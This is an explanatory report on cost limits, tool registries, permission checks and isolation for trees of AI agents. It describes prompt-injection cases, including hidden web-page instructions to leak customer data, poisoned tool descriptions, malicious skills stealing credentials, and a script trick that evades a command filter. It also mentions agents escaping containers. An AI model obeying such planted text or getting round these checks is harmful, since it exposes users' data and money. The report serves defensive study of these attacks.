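Sampled tokens are those the model generates, and prefill tokens are the input it has to process. Both types have a weight of 1 by default, so a call with 2,000 sampled and 30,000 prefill tokens counts as 32,000, and a limit of 100,000 covers three such calls. With a prefill weight of 0.1, as in the June change's example, the same call counts as 5,000 and the limit covers 20 calls.

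An operator can choose the weights so that the token limit corresponds to a dollar limit. If output costs $15 per million tokens and input costs $3, a prefill weight of 3/15 = 0.2 makes weighted tokens cost $15 per million, so a limit of 100,000 weighted tokens equals $1.50. This works only if all the agents use models with the same prices, because the configuration has one pair of weights for the whole run. Caching discounts would also change the conversion.

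Codex reminds its agents of the budget at intervals, by default after every tenth of the limit. These reminders can influence the agents but don't stop them. When the budget runs out, Codex aborts the agents' turns, but according to Vaughan it first lets responses in progress finish. Seven agents that had each just started a call of 32,000 tokens could therefore exceed a 100,000-token limit by almost 224,000. The limit protects against a tree of agents running all night, but an operator who can't accept the overrun has to set it lower.

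| Setting | What it counts | Whole tree? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code usage limits | Use by every agent, and by other sessions | Yes | The child ends with an error, sometimes with partial output |
| Claude Code maximum turns | One child's turns | No | The parent receives output marked as partial |
| Codex shared budget | Weighted tokens in one run | Yes | Current responses finish, then Codex aborts the turns |
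| OpenClaw run timeout | Seconds in one child's run | No | The run times out |

OpenClaw's example configuration sets the timeout at 15 minutes. That limits each child's cost indirectly, but at the rates above, 3,125 children could still spend $11,250 in those 15 minutes.

The Responses API has a setting that caps the number of tool calls, but it doesn't work in multi-agent mode. The API reports token usage when a response is complete. An application can add up these reports and stop sending requests once the total is too high, but it can't use them to halt a response that is already running, which may contain the work of many agents.

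### Several caps at a gateway

A company with many users needs limits that cover more than one run. It can set these at a gateway that every model call passes through. Gateways such as the open-source LiteLLM can apply separate caps to a login key, a session and a team. A call should go ahead only if it fits under all of them, so the most it may cost is

min(*r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ)

where each *r* is what remains under one cap. If a session has $4 left and the team has $1.50 left for the month, the next call may cost at most $1.50.

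A monthly team cap limits the company's spending, but one faulty tree of agents can use it up in an afternoon and leave the rest of the team without access. A session cap confines that loss to one job, and a cap on each agent stops one child from spending the whole session's budget.

A session cap covers the whole tree only if every child sends the root's session ID with its calls, so that the gateway can tell they belong together. If the harness gives each child a new ID, 13 agents under a $10 session cap can spend a total of $130. The total allowance also grows with each child if every child gets its own key and its own allowance. The harness or the gateway should set the session ID, because an agent that can choose its own can get a full balance again by switching to a new one.

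Operators also need to distinguish a cap from an alert. A monthly budget that only emails an administrator doesn't stop agents from spending. If 20 children together spend $288 an hour, they will spend $2,304 before a warning that is eight hours late arrives.

When a gateway refuses a call, the agent's parent needs the reason. In Claude Code, a foreground child that hits a usage limit returns any text it has written, with a note that it didn't finish. If it has written nothing, the parent gets an error. A background child counts as failed, and the parent receives the error with the child's last output. Without this information, the parent might treat a partial result as complete or start another child that hits the same limit. The label for children that reach their maximum number of turns is recent and requires version 2.1.246.

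### The way back to the parent

OpenAI advises developers to have child agents return summaries instead of raw intermediate output, so that the parent agent can concentrate on requirements and decisions. This saves tokens, but it also removes the text the parent would need to check the summary.

Suppose a child in the web shop job visits a supplier's website, where a hidden line instructs AI agents to send the shop's customer list to a certain address. An agent that reads this line on the page might recognise it as an attack. If the child is fooled, it may report that the supplier needs the customer list before it can quote a price. The parent sees only this ordinary sentence, sent by an agent it started, so it has less reason for suspicion than the child had. The parent may also have permission to send email, which the child lacked.

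Claude Code's scan of reports would miss the sentence about the supplier, because it neither imitates the harness's messages nor mentions permission settings. Claude Code also places a header above each report, stating that instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user. The header addresses the right problem, but it is still text that the model has to interpret. In auto mode, a classifier also reviews the child's work and its final report before the parent gets them. The strongest protection is the permission checks on whatever the parent does next, which apply however convincing the report is.

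An application that uses the Responses API has less opportunity to check what a child returns. The child's final answer goes straight to its parent, and messages between agents are encrypted in the application's records. The application can tell which agent wrote to which and can display text a child outputs, but it can't scan the message before the parent receives it.

Nesting adds further summaries. In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from its direct children, combines them and passes the result up. A finding from the fifth level goes through five reports before it reaches the root. If each report had an 80% chance of keeping an important caveat, such as "I couldn't run the tests", the chance that it reached the root would be

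0.8⁵ = 33%

The 80% figure is only an illustration, but any regular loss builds up the same way. The root can also shorten its children's reports again in its own answer, so the user may read only that last summary. For developers who need a child's exact words, Anthropic recommends instructing the root to preserve them.

A platform can reduce both problems by requiring fixed fields instead of free text. For the orders file, the fields might be the files changed, the test command, its exit code and the location of the full output. The harness can fill in the exit code itself, so the parent doesn't have to rely on the child's account of whether the tests passed. For material from the web, the report can include the source address and the exact passage behind each claim, marked as untrusted. These longer reports offset some of the savings from using child agents, so they make most sense for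 findings that will lead to an action the platform can't undo.

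## Tool registries and what audits of them have found

Many of the tools that agents pass on to their child agents come from publishers outside the platform. Operators usually find these tools in a registry, and before using one they need to settle three separate questions: whether the publisher is who it claims to be, whether the tool is safe, and whether a particular agent may use it. A shipping tool that really was published by the courier company it names could still have a flaw that lets strangers read the web shop's files. Even if a payment tool has no flaws, the child agent that edits the orders file doesn't need it.

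### From publication to a call

The main public catalogue is the official MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others support. It is still in preview. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers there on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 on 14 July.

A sample entry from the Model Context Protocol project, which runs the registry, contains:

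- a name, io.github.username/email-integration-mcp, whose first part identifies the publisher
- a title and a one-line description, "Send emails and manage email accounts"
- a version number, 1.0.0
- the package to install, here from npm, a public host for JavaScript code

An entry for a remote server, which runs on the publisher's own machines, gives a web address in place of the package. Neither kind of entry contains the tool definitions the model will need (each tool's name, description and argument schema). An argument schema lists the arguments a tool accepts, such as a parcel's weight in grams, and their types. The server sends the definitions when a harness connects to it.

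Suppose a courier publishes a server with a tool called get_shipping_rate, and the web shop wants its agents to use it.

1. **Publication.** The courier proves that it controls its domain and submits an entry that points to its package or server.
2. **Discovery.** Marketplaces copy new entries from the official registry, perhaps once an hour, and may add ratings or security checks. The shop finds the courier's server in one of them.
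3. **Approval.** Someone at the shop accepts the server at a particular version.
4. **Loading.** The harness starts the package or connects to the address, requests the list of tools and puts their definitions in the model's context.
5. **Call.** The model requests get_shipping_rate with a weight and a destination. The harness checks whether this agent may make the call, then passes it to the server.

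For step 5, a harness keeps its own internal registry of tools. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes one in a Python version of Codex. Each tool call goes through a policy check, then an approval check by a second model or the user, and then runs in a sandbox.

### What the official registry checks

The registry mainly checks names. Under the Model Context Protocol project's current rules, a user logged in with the GitHub account alice can publish only under io.github.alice. The owner of example.com can publish under com.example after placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name. Ordinary members once could too, so any of them could have overwritten the organisation's entries. The registry also checks who owns the package, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry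 Server.json Requirements* (2026), a mirror of the official rules.

A verified name shows who controls an account or domain, but not whether the account or domain belongs to the company a user has in mind. Anyone can open a GitHub account with a name that resembles the company's.

The registry leaves scanning code for security flaws to package hosts such as npm and to the marketplaces, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities, and Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A removed entry gets the status "deleted" but stays readable, so each marketplace has to act on that status itself.

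Many broken servers remain listed. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the active npm entries that run locally and tried to start each one. Of these, 195 worked, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two had no package to install. Because Afsar tried each server only once, some of the 150 failures may have been temporary.

### A private registry and a public collection of skills

The official registry accepts only servers that the public can reach or install. Its maintainers recommend that a company run its own registry for internal servers, which can use the same interface so that existing agent software works with it. The web shop's private registry could list its order database, the approved version of the courier's package, and the kinds of agent that may load each. Only the shop can decide which agents those are, since nobody else knows what its agents are for.

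A company also has to decide which servers to admit to its registry. Stacklok publishes the criteria for ToolHive, its curated registry, and combines automated checks with manual review. A server needs an accepted open-source licence, and thresholds for stars, maintainers and community activity help separate "Verified" servers from "Experimental" ones. Stacklok repeats the automated checks regularly.

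ClawHub, the main public collection of skills for OpenClaw, was much more open. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing one required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers gave them names similar to those of popular skills. They also inflated download counts and ratings, which is a reason not to rely heavily on popularity thresholds.

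### Audits of MCP servers

Most audits of MCP servers look for flaws that an outsider could exploit, whether or not the publisher meant harm. Automated scanners raise far too many false alarms. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and got more than 37,000 running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts that the team checked by hand were real. The useful audits are therefore the ones that confirmed their findings, such as *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser), *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026).

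| Audit | Servers examined | How people confirmed flaws | Confirmed flaws | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 code repositories | Manual review of 438 alerts | 93 | Alerts that an AI filter had discarded |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121, with 100 sampled for confirmation | Attempts to reproduce 150 reports in virtual machines | 124 | Attacks that combine several servers |
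| Padilla | 414 live servers on the internet | Tests on the live servers and manual review | 68 | Local servers and those that require a login |

Oliveira and Fiser of the security company TrendAI had an AI agent search the code. It raised 17,558 alerts, and a second pass left just over 15,000. A stricter agent then examined a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438, of which the researchers confirmed 93, or about 4% of the sample. They applied that 4% to 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 have an exploitable flaw. But the 4% is a share of alerts, not of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 alerts gives about 610 flaws, in an unknown number of repositories. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 alerts the stricter agent discarded.

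Zha and colleagues searched for flaws in single tools and for attacks that need several tools from the same server. In their main example, one tool runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as those that delete files, and another tool writes files. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a script with the second tool, then run the script with the first. Each tool seems reasonable alone, as do the tools in the harmful combinations that Spera and Muruaga studied.

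Their scanner produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved more than one tool. In the 100 sampled servers, the researchers reproduced 124 of 150 reported attacks, including 19 of the 20 that used several tools. None of those 19 worked when the researchers ran only the last tool in the sequence, so the earlier steps were necessary. The other scanners they tried on the same servers were right at most 51% of the time. The filters that made their scanner more accurate also made it miss real flaws. With the filters switched off, it found 44 more in the sample, along with hundreds of false ones.

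The servers in this audit date from April to July 2025. The official registry opened in September 2025, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), so the results cover an earlier and smaller population of servers.

Padilla tested running servers, which can expose configuration faults. The audit's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access, but this doesn't measure how common authentication is, because Padilla tested only servers that required none. In one of the wider scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. Three days later, 41.6% of those 464 servers had disappeared, so an audit of remote servers can go out of date within a week.

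Public vulnerability records give a much lower count. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 confirmed MCP flaws among 119 candidate records in February 2026. These records include only flaws that someone found and reported, so the low count is weak evidence of how safe the servers are.

### Audits of skills

Audits of skills mostly look for deliberate attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and narrowed them down in three steps:

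1. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in a container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 independently and agreed that 157 were malicious, which is 0.16% of all the skills.

Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before attacking would have passed. The team later rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills it had not confirmed. About 93% contained triggers that had not fired during the test, and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. At the 1.9% rate, the full group would contain around 80 more attacks, plus an unknown number among the skills whose triggers had not fired. The team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

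Other audits also confirmed malicious behaviour in well under 1% of skills. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 from seven registries, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 with hidden attacks among 134,934. These totals depend on how much the researchers had time to check. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed cases from ClawHub but says the team couldn't review every flagged skill. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) points out that a scan also misses skills that a registry has already deleted.

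These rates are based on uploads, so an operator can't treat them as the chance that a newly installed skill is malicious. That chance depends on which skills people install, and attackers work to get theirs ranked highly. A few attackers also account for much of the total, so one new campaign could change the rate within days. One attacker was behind 54% of the cases that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces its 703 malicious ClawHub skills to a few large campaigns.

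Scanning by the registries is only partly effective. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that claim to run security checks. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, one scanner caught 8.7% of malicious skills. Another caught 84%, but 43% of its alarms were false.

### Why a tool's description is a risk

A model reads each tool's description to decide when to use it. If the publisher adds an instruction there, such as a request to include private data in every call, the model reads that too. This is a form of prompt injection. Loading the definition puts the text in the agent's context, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the tool, and a sandbox around the server doesn't prevent it.

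Skills have the same weakness on a larger scale, since they consist mostly of instructions. Liu and colleagues found 632 problems in the 157 malicious skills, and 84% of these were in the instruction files, so a scanner that examines only code would miss most of them.

MCP also lets publishers label a tool as read-only or destructive. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had no such labels. A platform can use the labels to decide when to ask a person, but it shouldn't base permissions on them, because a malicious publisher can label a destructive tool as harmless.

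### How an approved tool can change

When the shop installs a local package, it can keep the version it approved. A remote server runs on the publisher's machines, and the publisher can replace its code or tool descriptions at any time. In August 2026, half of the official registry's entries offered only a remote server. The Model Context Protocol project doesn't let publishers edit the entry for a published version, but they can still change the server it points to.

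The harness may not detect such a change. *ETDI* (2025) explains that MCP clients typically don't recheck a tool's full definition after the user approves it. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that clients don't alert users when a definition changes, and that an attacker could make many small changes that each look harmless.

*ProbeID* (2026) tested tools on 16 servers by sending them the same requests over 77 days. Seven tools changed their answers while every server reported the same version throughout, so a version number isn't enough to detect such changes. The changes weren't necessarily malicious, since one of these tools reports current conditions and should give new answers.

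Each of the usual remedies leaves some of the risk in place:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a local package to one version and checking its hash, a fingerprint of the contents | Unnoticed replacement of the package | Flaws already in that version, and changes in other packages it uses unless the operator pins those too |
| The publisher's digital signature | Changes by anyone without the publisher's key | A malicious publisher, or a thief with the key |
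| Review before approval | Problems the reviewer can recognise | Later changes and dormant attacks |
| New approval when a tool's definition changes | Unnoticed changes to descriptions and argument schemas | New behaviour behind the same definition, and hurried approvals |

Requiring new approval after every change may be practical for a small private registry. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the official registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, and 3.3% got a new description. At these rates, a company with 50 approved servers would expect about six changed entries a month, one or two of them with a new description. Bharti had no data on the definitions that servers send to harnesses, which may change more often.

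Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of the description changes among servers already in the registry, because most of the servers that changed had no earlier changes. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole catalogue.

A hash of a tool's definition can't detect a change in behaviour that leaves the definition the same. *ProbeID* compares a tool's answers with earlier ones before letting an agent use the tool. In simulated attacks, this cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but the check accepted four of the seven tools that had changed in real use. For a remote tool that handles sensitive data, the shop would be safer running its own copy of the server, if the publisher offers one. Otherwise, it has to limit what the tool can receive.

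### When a child agent finds its own tools

A child agent that can search a registry may find a tool its parent never had. Under attenuation, the child may load that tool only if it was already in the parent's scope. A platform can still allow some discovery by defining the root's scope as every tool in the company's private registry. Any descendant with that scope can then load an approved tool when it needs one, but in the worst case it could use every tool in the registry. The envelope that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose has the same worst case.

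The harness can't enforce this alone if the child has a shell. Afsar started each server in the sample with npm's standard launch command, and a child with access to npm could do the same with any public package, approved or not. The platform can prevent this by using egress control to block the public npm registry and offering a mirror that holds only approved packages. Egress control also helps with skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes how a harmless-looking skill can instruct an agent to download a second, malicious one.

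Sibling agents can also carry out the script attack that Zha and colleagues describe, if one can write files and the other can run commands in the same directory. The scanner checks one server at a time, so it would miss this combination if the two tools came from different servers.

Wang and Sengupta give each child its own approval context. This should prevent an approval for one child from covering its siblings, but a person might have to answer the same question for all 13 agents in a tree. Approving a tool once for each kind of agent, in the private registry, would avoid the repeated questions.

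### The cost of loading definitions for every child

The harness has to load the tool definitions again for every child, and they take up space in every model call. If *A* agents make *n* calls each, with *t* tools whose definitions average *d* tokens, the definitions add

*A* × *n* × *t* × *d*

input tokens. The working servers in Afsar's sample had a median of 8 tools and an average of about 14, and one had 300. Five average servers would give each agent 70 tools. At an illustrative 200 tokens per definition, that is 14,000 tokens per call. A tree of 13 agents making ten calls each would send 1.82 million tokens of definitions, which cost $5.46 at $3 per million before any caching discount. In the tree of 3,906 agents described earlier, with five calls each, the definitions would cost about $820, more than twice as much as the rest of the input. Wang and Sengupta's harness allows at most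 100 agents per session, which would limit the cost to $42 at ten calls each.

Giving each child only the tools it needs saves most of this. With five tools per agent, the 13 agents would send 130,000 tokens of definitions, which would cost 39 cents. Children with different tool lists can't share a cached prompt, but even if the short lists got no discount, caching would have to cut the price of the 70-tool list by 93% to match them.

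A harness can also start a child with a single search tool and load other tool definitions when the child requests them. This keeps the first calls small, but each addition causes a cache miss, and the provider then charges the full price for the history. The extra charge is small if the child adds tools early, while its history is short, but if it adds one on its thirtieth call, with 60,000 tokens of history, the input for that call would cost up to 18 cents.

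## Experiments on permission checks and isolation

Even a tool on a short approved list can do harm if an attacker chooses how the agent uses it. An operator therefore needs to know how many attacks a permission check stops and how much ordinary work it blocks. Researchers measure both on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in simulated workplaces. Several experiments below use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service, the chat program Slack, and an office suite with email, files and a calendar. It pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, hidden in something the agent will read while doing the task.

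### Testing the check without the model

When an attack fails in such a test, either the check blocked it or the model ignored the planted text. Muruaga rules out the second explanation by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. The test software lets the agent make its first legitimate tool call and then inserts the benchmark's own harmful call as if the model had requested it, so only a check outside the agent can stop the attack. The timing is realistic because planted text usually reaches an agent through the result of an earlier call.

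Muruaga ran 609 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs of user task and attack, each with and without the checks. AgentDojo lists no harmful tool call to insert for the other 340. Some attacks failed even without the checks because a step they depended on hadn't happened yet.

| Attack | Workplace | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing data out | Office | 90.0% | 0% |
| Sending money to the attacker | Bank | 75.0% | 0% |
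| Emailing data out | Travel | 90.0% | 0% |
| Posting data to a web page | Slack | 100% | 0% |
| Changing the account password | Bank | 87.5% | 0% |
| Deleting files or emails | Office | 48.8% | 5.0% |
| Creating a calendar event | Office | 97.5% | 30.0% |
| Changing a scheduled payment | Bank | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Making bookings or calendar entries | Travel | 86.7% | 0% |

Without the checks, attacks that send data or money out succeeded in 75–100% of cases; the checks stopped all of them in all four workplaces. Across the workplaces, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulate records or bookings.

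The difference comes from two kinds of check. Muruaga's forbidden combinations of actions were the main defence against data theft. Against deletion and manipulation, the system relied mainly on a statement, supplied by the user before the session starts, that lists the types of action the job needs. This check fails when an attack needs the same types of action as the job. If the user wants a meeting in the calendar, the check has to permit new events, and it can't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's. Such overlaps account for 14 of the 18 attacks that got through. The other four deleted files, which worked because the forbidden combinations didn't include reading and then deleting.

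Muruaga also applied the rules to 1,054 prepared cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent, without running a model. The rules stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that do direct harm with a single permitted action. For example, an agent allowed to make payments can pay the wrong person without completing any forbidden pair.

The 0% success rates for data theft confirm that the code does what the composition theorem predicts when the list of forbidden pairs is complete. They don't measure how often a real operator would have a complete list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate for data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

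The design is limited because it inserts the attack at one fixed moment. A real attacker could spread harmful calls among legitimate ones over many turns, or try something else after a refusal. Muruaga wrote 24 further attack variants with full knowledge of the system, including an eight-step sequence padded with harmless actions. The checks stopped 23. The other succeeded by splitting the theft across two sessions, because the record of past actions covers only one session. Nobody outside the project has tried to defeat the system in these tests.

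### The cost in completed work

To measure how much legitimate work the checks block, Muruaga ran all 949 pairs three times with a live model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted how often the agent finished the user's task. In the strict setting, the system refuses any high-impact action that would need a person's approval. The interactive setting simulates a person who grants that approval when nothing else blocks the action. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one.

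| Workplace | No checks | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Bank | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The loss could be larger in a spawn tree. Suppose a job needs three child agents to succeed, and each succeeds as often as the single agent did in the office tasks. If their failures are independent and the parent doesn't retry, the chance that all three succeed is

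0.962³ = 89% without checks, and 0.815³ = 54% in the strict setting

A parent that reads the refusal and assigns the work differently could recover some of this, but the experiment had no parent agents.

The checks take almost no time. Muruaga's typically took 0.05 milliseconds per action, and the ChainCaps proxy, which attaches limits to data, added 0.13 milliseconds per tool call. The main drawback of the checks is therefore the work they block.

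### Tests in which the model can refuse

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with live models and real tool calls. They gave five models 56 tasks containing attacks and 26 harmless ones, and ran each task three times with and without the proxy. The proxy cut the share of successful attacks from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The models completed all of the harmless tasks without the proxy and 96–100% with it.

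In this design, the attack success rate without a defence depends on the model as well as the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 67.8% of the attacks and the newer Sonnet 4.6 only 25.2%, but with ChainCaps the two were close, at 4.8% and 3.6%. The tasks concentrate on the chained attacks that ChainCaps is meant to stop, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Most of the attacks that still succeeded hid the harmful step in a script or shell command, where the proxy couldn't follow the data.

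The team also replayed recorded runs through ChainCaps and simplified versions of two other defences, one that labels data by its sensitivity and one that isolates each tool call. On the recordings from GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attack runs, and the others blocked 16.1% and 10.1%. Because the team built the simplified versions itself, this compares the underlying rules, not the finished products. ChainCaps scored far lower here than the live results would suggest, probably because in many recordings the model never attempted the harmful step.

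A different approach lets a language model write the policy for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so that an agent may send Slack messages to Alice but to nobody else. The policy changes as the agent works:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes an initial policy. If the user wants the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, the first policy allows only a search for that email.
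2. The email turns out to ask for a summary on Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for this.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. This one does, so it needs approval. A change that only narrows the policy takes effect at once.
4. Another email contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for it and proposes adding the email tool, the change again needs approval.

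A person or a fixed setting can approve policy updates, and only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with Progent, compared with 39.9% without it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The protection in step 4 depends on the approver, since a setting that approves everything would let the planted request through.

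Muruaga compared an earlier version of Progent, which lacked the solver, with the forbidden-pair system, using the same model and hand-written policies for both. Neither system let any attack through. Progent completed 59.7% of the bank tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, against 58.8% and 86.7% for Muruaga's system in the interactive setting. The weighted difference was 1.6 points, within the two-point margin Muruaga had set in advance for treating the systems as equivalent. Muruaga gives no attack rate for the model without a defence, so some of the attacks may have failed against the model alone. The published data also omit the raw results for Progent.

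Progent did worse in another comparison, where a model wrote its policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, ran it on all 949 AgentDojo pairs with GPT-4o and compared it with their own system, which issues a short-lived permit for each tool call. Both let through about 5% of attacks. Under attack, the agent finished 59.6% of the users' tasks with Progent, 74.9% with AGENTCAP and 73.6% with no defence. According to the paper, Progent's generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. The source of the policies may explain why Progent kept pace in the other comparison but not in this one, although the two also used different models.

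### Who wrote the policies

In most of these experiments, the people who designed a system also wrote its policies for the benchmark, knowing which tools the agents would have and what users would ask for. Muruaga also corrected unworkable policies between the trial runs and the final runs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao were stricter. They wrote each policy from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze it before the evaluation. But they still knew the tasks in advance, and an operator of a general-purpose agent rarely has a complete list of future tasks.

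Jiang and colleagues measured how much the author matters by giving ChainCaps tool descriptions of three qualities:

| Tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive descriptions also blocked half the legitimate work. The checklist result is encouraging for operators without a security team, but it comes from a single set of tests.

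*DelegateGuard* reports a similar experiment on the permissions that the root agent receives. With the narrowest workable permissions, none of 45 attacks succeeded. Adding one outside web address "for convenience" let 30 succeed, and the other 15 failed only because they relied on permissions that the system had already revoked. Several other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send, blocked every harmless task, so an operator would notice them within minutes. The extra address caused no errors, and normal use would not reveal it before an attack.

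### Real and simulated child agents

Few of the tests involved a tree. In the AgentDojo and ChainCaps experiments described above, one agent worked alone.

| Test | Child agents | Who wrote the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga, AgentDojo | None | The designer |
| Muruaga, delegation chains | Simulated, in chains of 2 to 8 steps | The designer |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Experts, in the best case |
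| Shi and colleagues, main results | None | A language model |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, delegation tests | Nine scripted attempts at misuse | The designers |
| *DelegateGuard*, conversation test | Live models, up to two levels deep | The designers |
| Yu | One scripted case with protections and one without | The designer |

Muruaga used 99 delegation chains to test the code that narrows permissions from one agent to the next. A script made the agents' requests, and the system correctly allowed them in 23 chains and refused them in 76. The chains included attempts to exceed an inherited scope or to spread a forbidden combination across several agents. The experiment did not include a model deciding what to delegate or a child agent summarising a poisoned document for its parent.

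Muruaga's check only covers actions within one session, which matters more in a tree of agents than for a single agent. If a harness opens a new session for each child, one child can read a contract and another can send it, and the check will miss the pair because no session records both actions. The protection therefore requires the whole tree to share one session.

Yu tested Metis with and without its permission gate and filtered tool list. With both protections in place, Metis blocked a child agent's unauthorised action and hid all five tools that the child could have used to escape its limits. With both removed, the action went through and all five tools were visible. The evidence is very thin because Yu ran only one case per condition and removed both protections together. It shows that the protections were connected and working, but not how much each contributes or how often they would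 fail.

The conversation test in *DelegateGuard* comes closest to a working tree of agents. It uses five office jobs, such as summarising a confidential contract, and three arrangements of agents. In the first, the main agent delegates to a single worker. In the second, it delegates to a planner, which delegates to an executor. In the third, a second worker reads what the first has left in shared memory. The attacker's text arrives through a tool result, shared memory or a message from another agent. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked runs, each with a harmless counterpart.

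A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, played all the agents. They wrote to each other freely, and after a refusal they could revise their plan once. In one run, the agent requested the same forbidden transmission again after the refusal. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the checks and in nine with them. With the checks, the agents also completed all 45 harmless runs.

All nine leaks came from the code-review job, where the agent has to post a public comment. The agent is allowed to post there, so a check that ignores the content of a message will pass a comment that contains the secret. In a related scripted test, a monitor that read the content stopped every leak but also blocked 80% of the harmless tasks, because they had to send the same confidential material to a legitimate recipient. An operator could reserve content checks for the few destinations that outsiders can read.

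The paper also tests a case that only matters when agents delegate, in which the user cancels the main task and a waiting worker then tries to send its result. A plain list of permitted destinations allowed all five such attempts because the destination was still on the list. *DelegateGuard* refused all five because cancelling a parent's permission also cancels any permissions derived from it.

Tests of products that people use are rarer still. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) started child agents in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, the child could write files outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. This satisfies attenuation, but the children inherited their parents' permissions in full.

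### Two virtual machines for one agent

The permission tests all assume that an attacker can't bypass or tamper with the check. Agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines in practice, so the checking software itself needs protection. Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues presented in November 2026, protects it by moving it to a separate virtual machine.

Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines. The processor shields each machine's memory from the host computer and from the other machine. The first machine runs the agent, its tools and its child agents. The second runs the OpenShell supervisor and holds the policies and the real credentials. The first machine has no network card or disk of its own. It has one channel for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the second machine through a block of memory that only the two machines can read.

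Suppose the test package in the web shop takes over the first machine's kernel. In an ordinary sandbox, the kernel enforces the file rules, so the package could read the cloud passwords. Under Airlock, the kernel has to request the file from the second machine, which checks the policy and denies the request. The package can't connect to an unlisted server either, because the second machine opens every outside connection.

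The threat model assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who may control everything in the first machine and have help from a malicious host operating system and hypervisor. The design trusts the processor, its firmware and all the software in the second machine. It doesn't cover physical attacks or attempts to shut the service down. It reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the ways an agent could secretly signal to the host, for example through the timing of its requests. It also doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted service, so an attacker could still upload files to an allowed address under the wrong account, as happened with Cowork.

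Airlock doesn't separate child agents from one another, because they all share the first machine. Giving each agent its own pair of machines would separate them, but the prototype uses 3 GB of memory per pair, so a tree of 13 agents would need 39 GB.

### What Airlock costs

| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between the two machines and back | The same signal sent through the host | 9.9 microseconds instead of 38.5 |
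| 64-byte message and reply | Two programs in one virtual machine | 30.9 microseconds instead of 35.3 |
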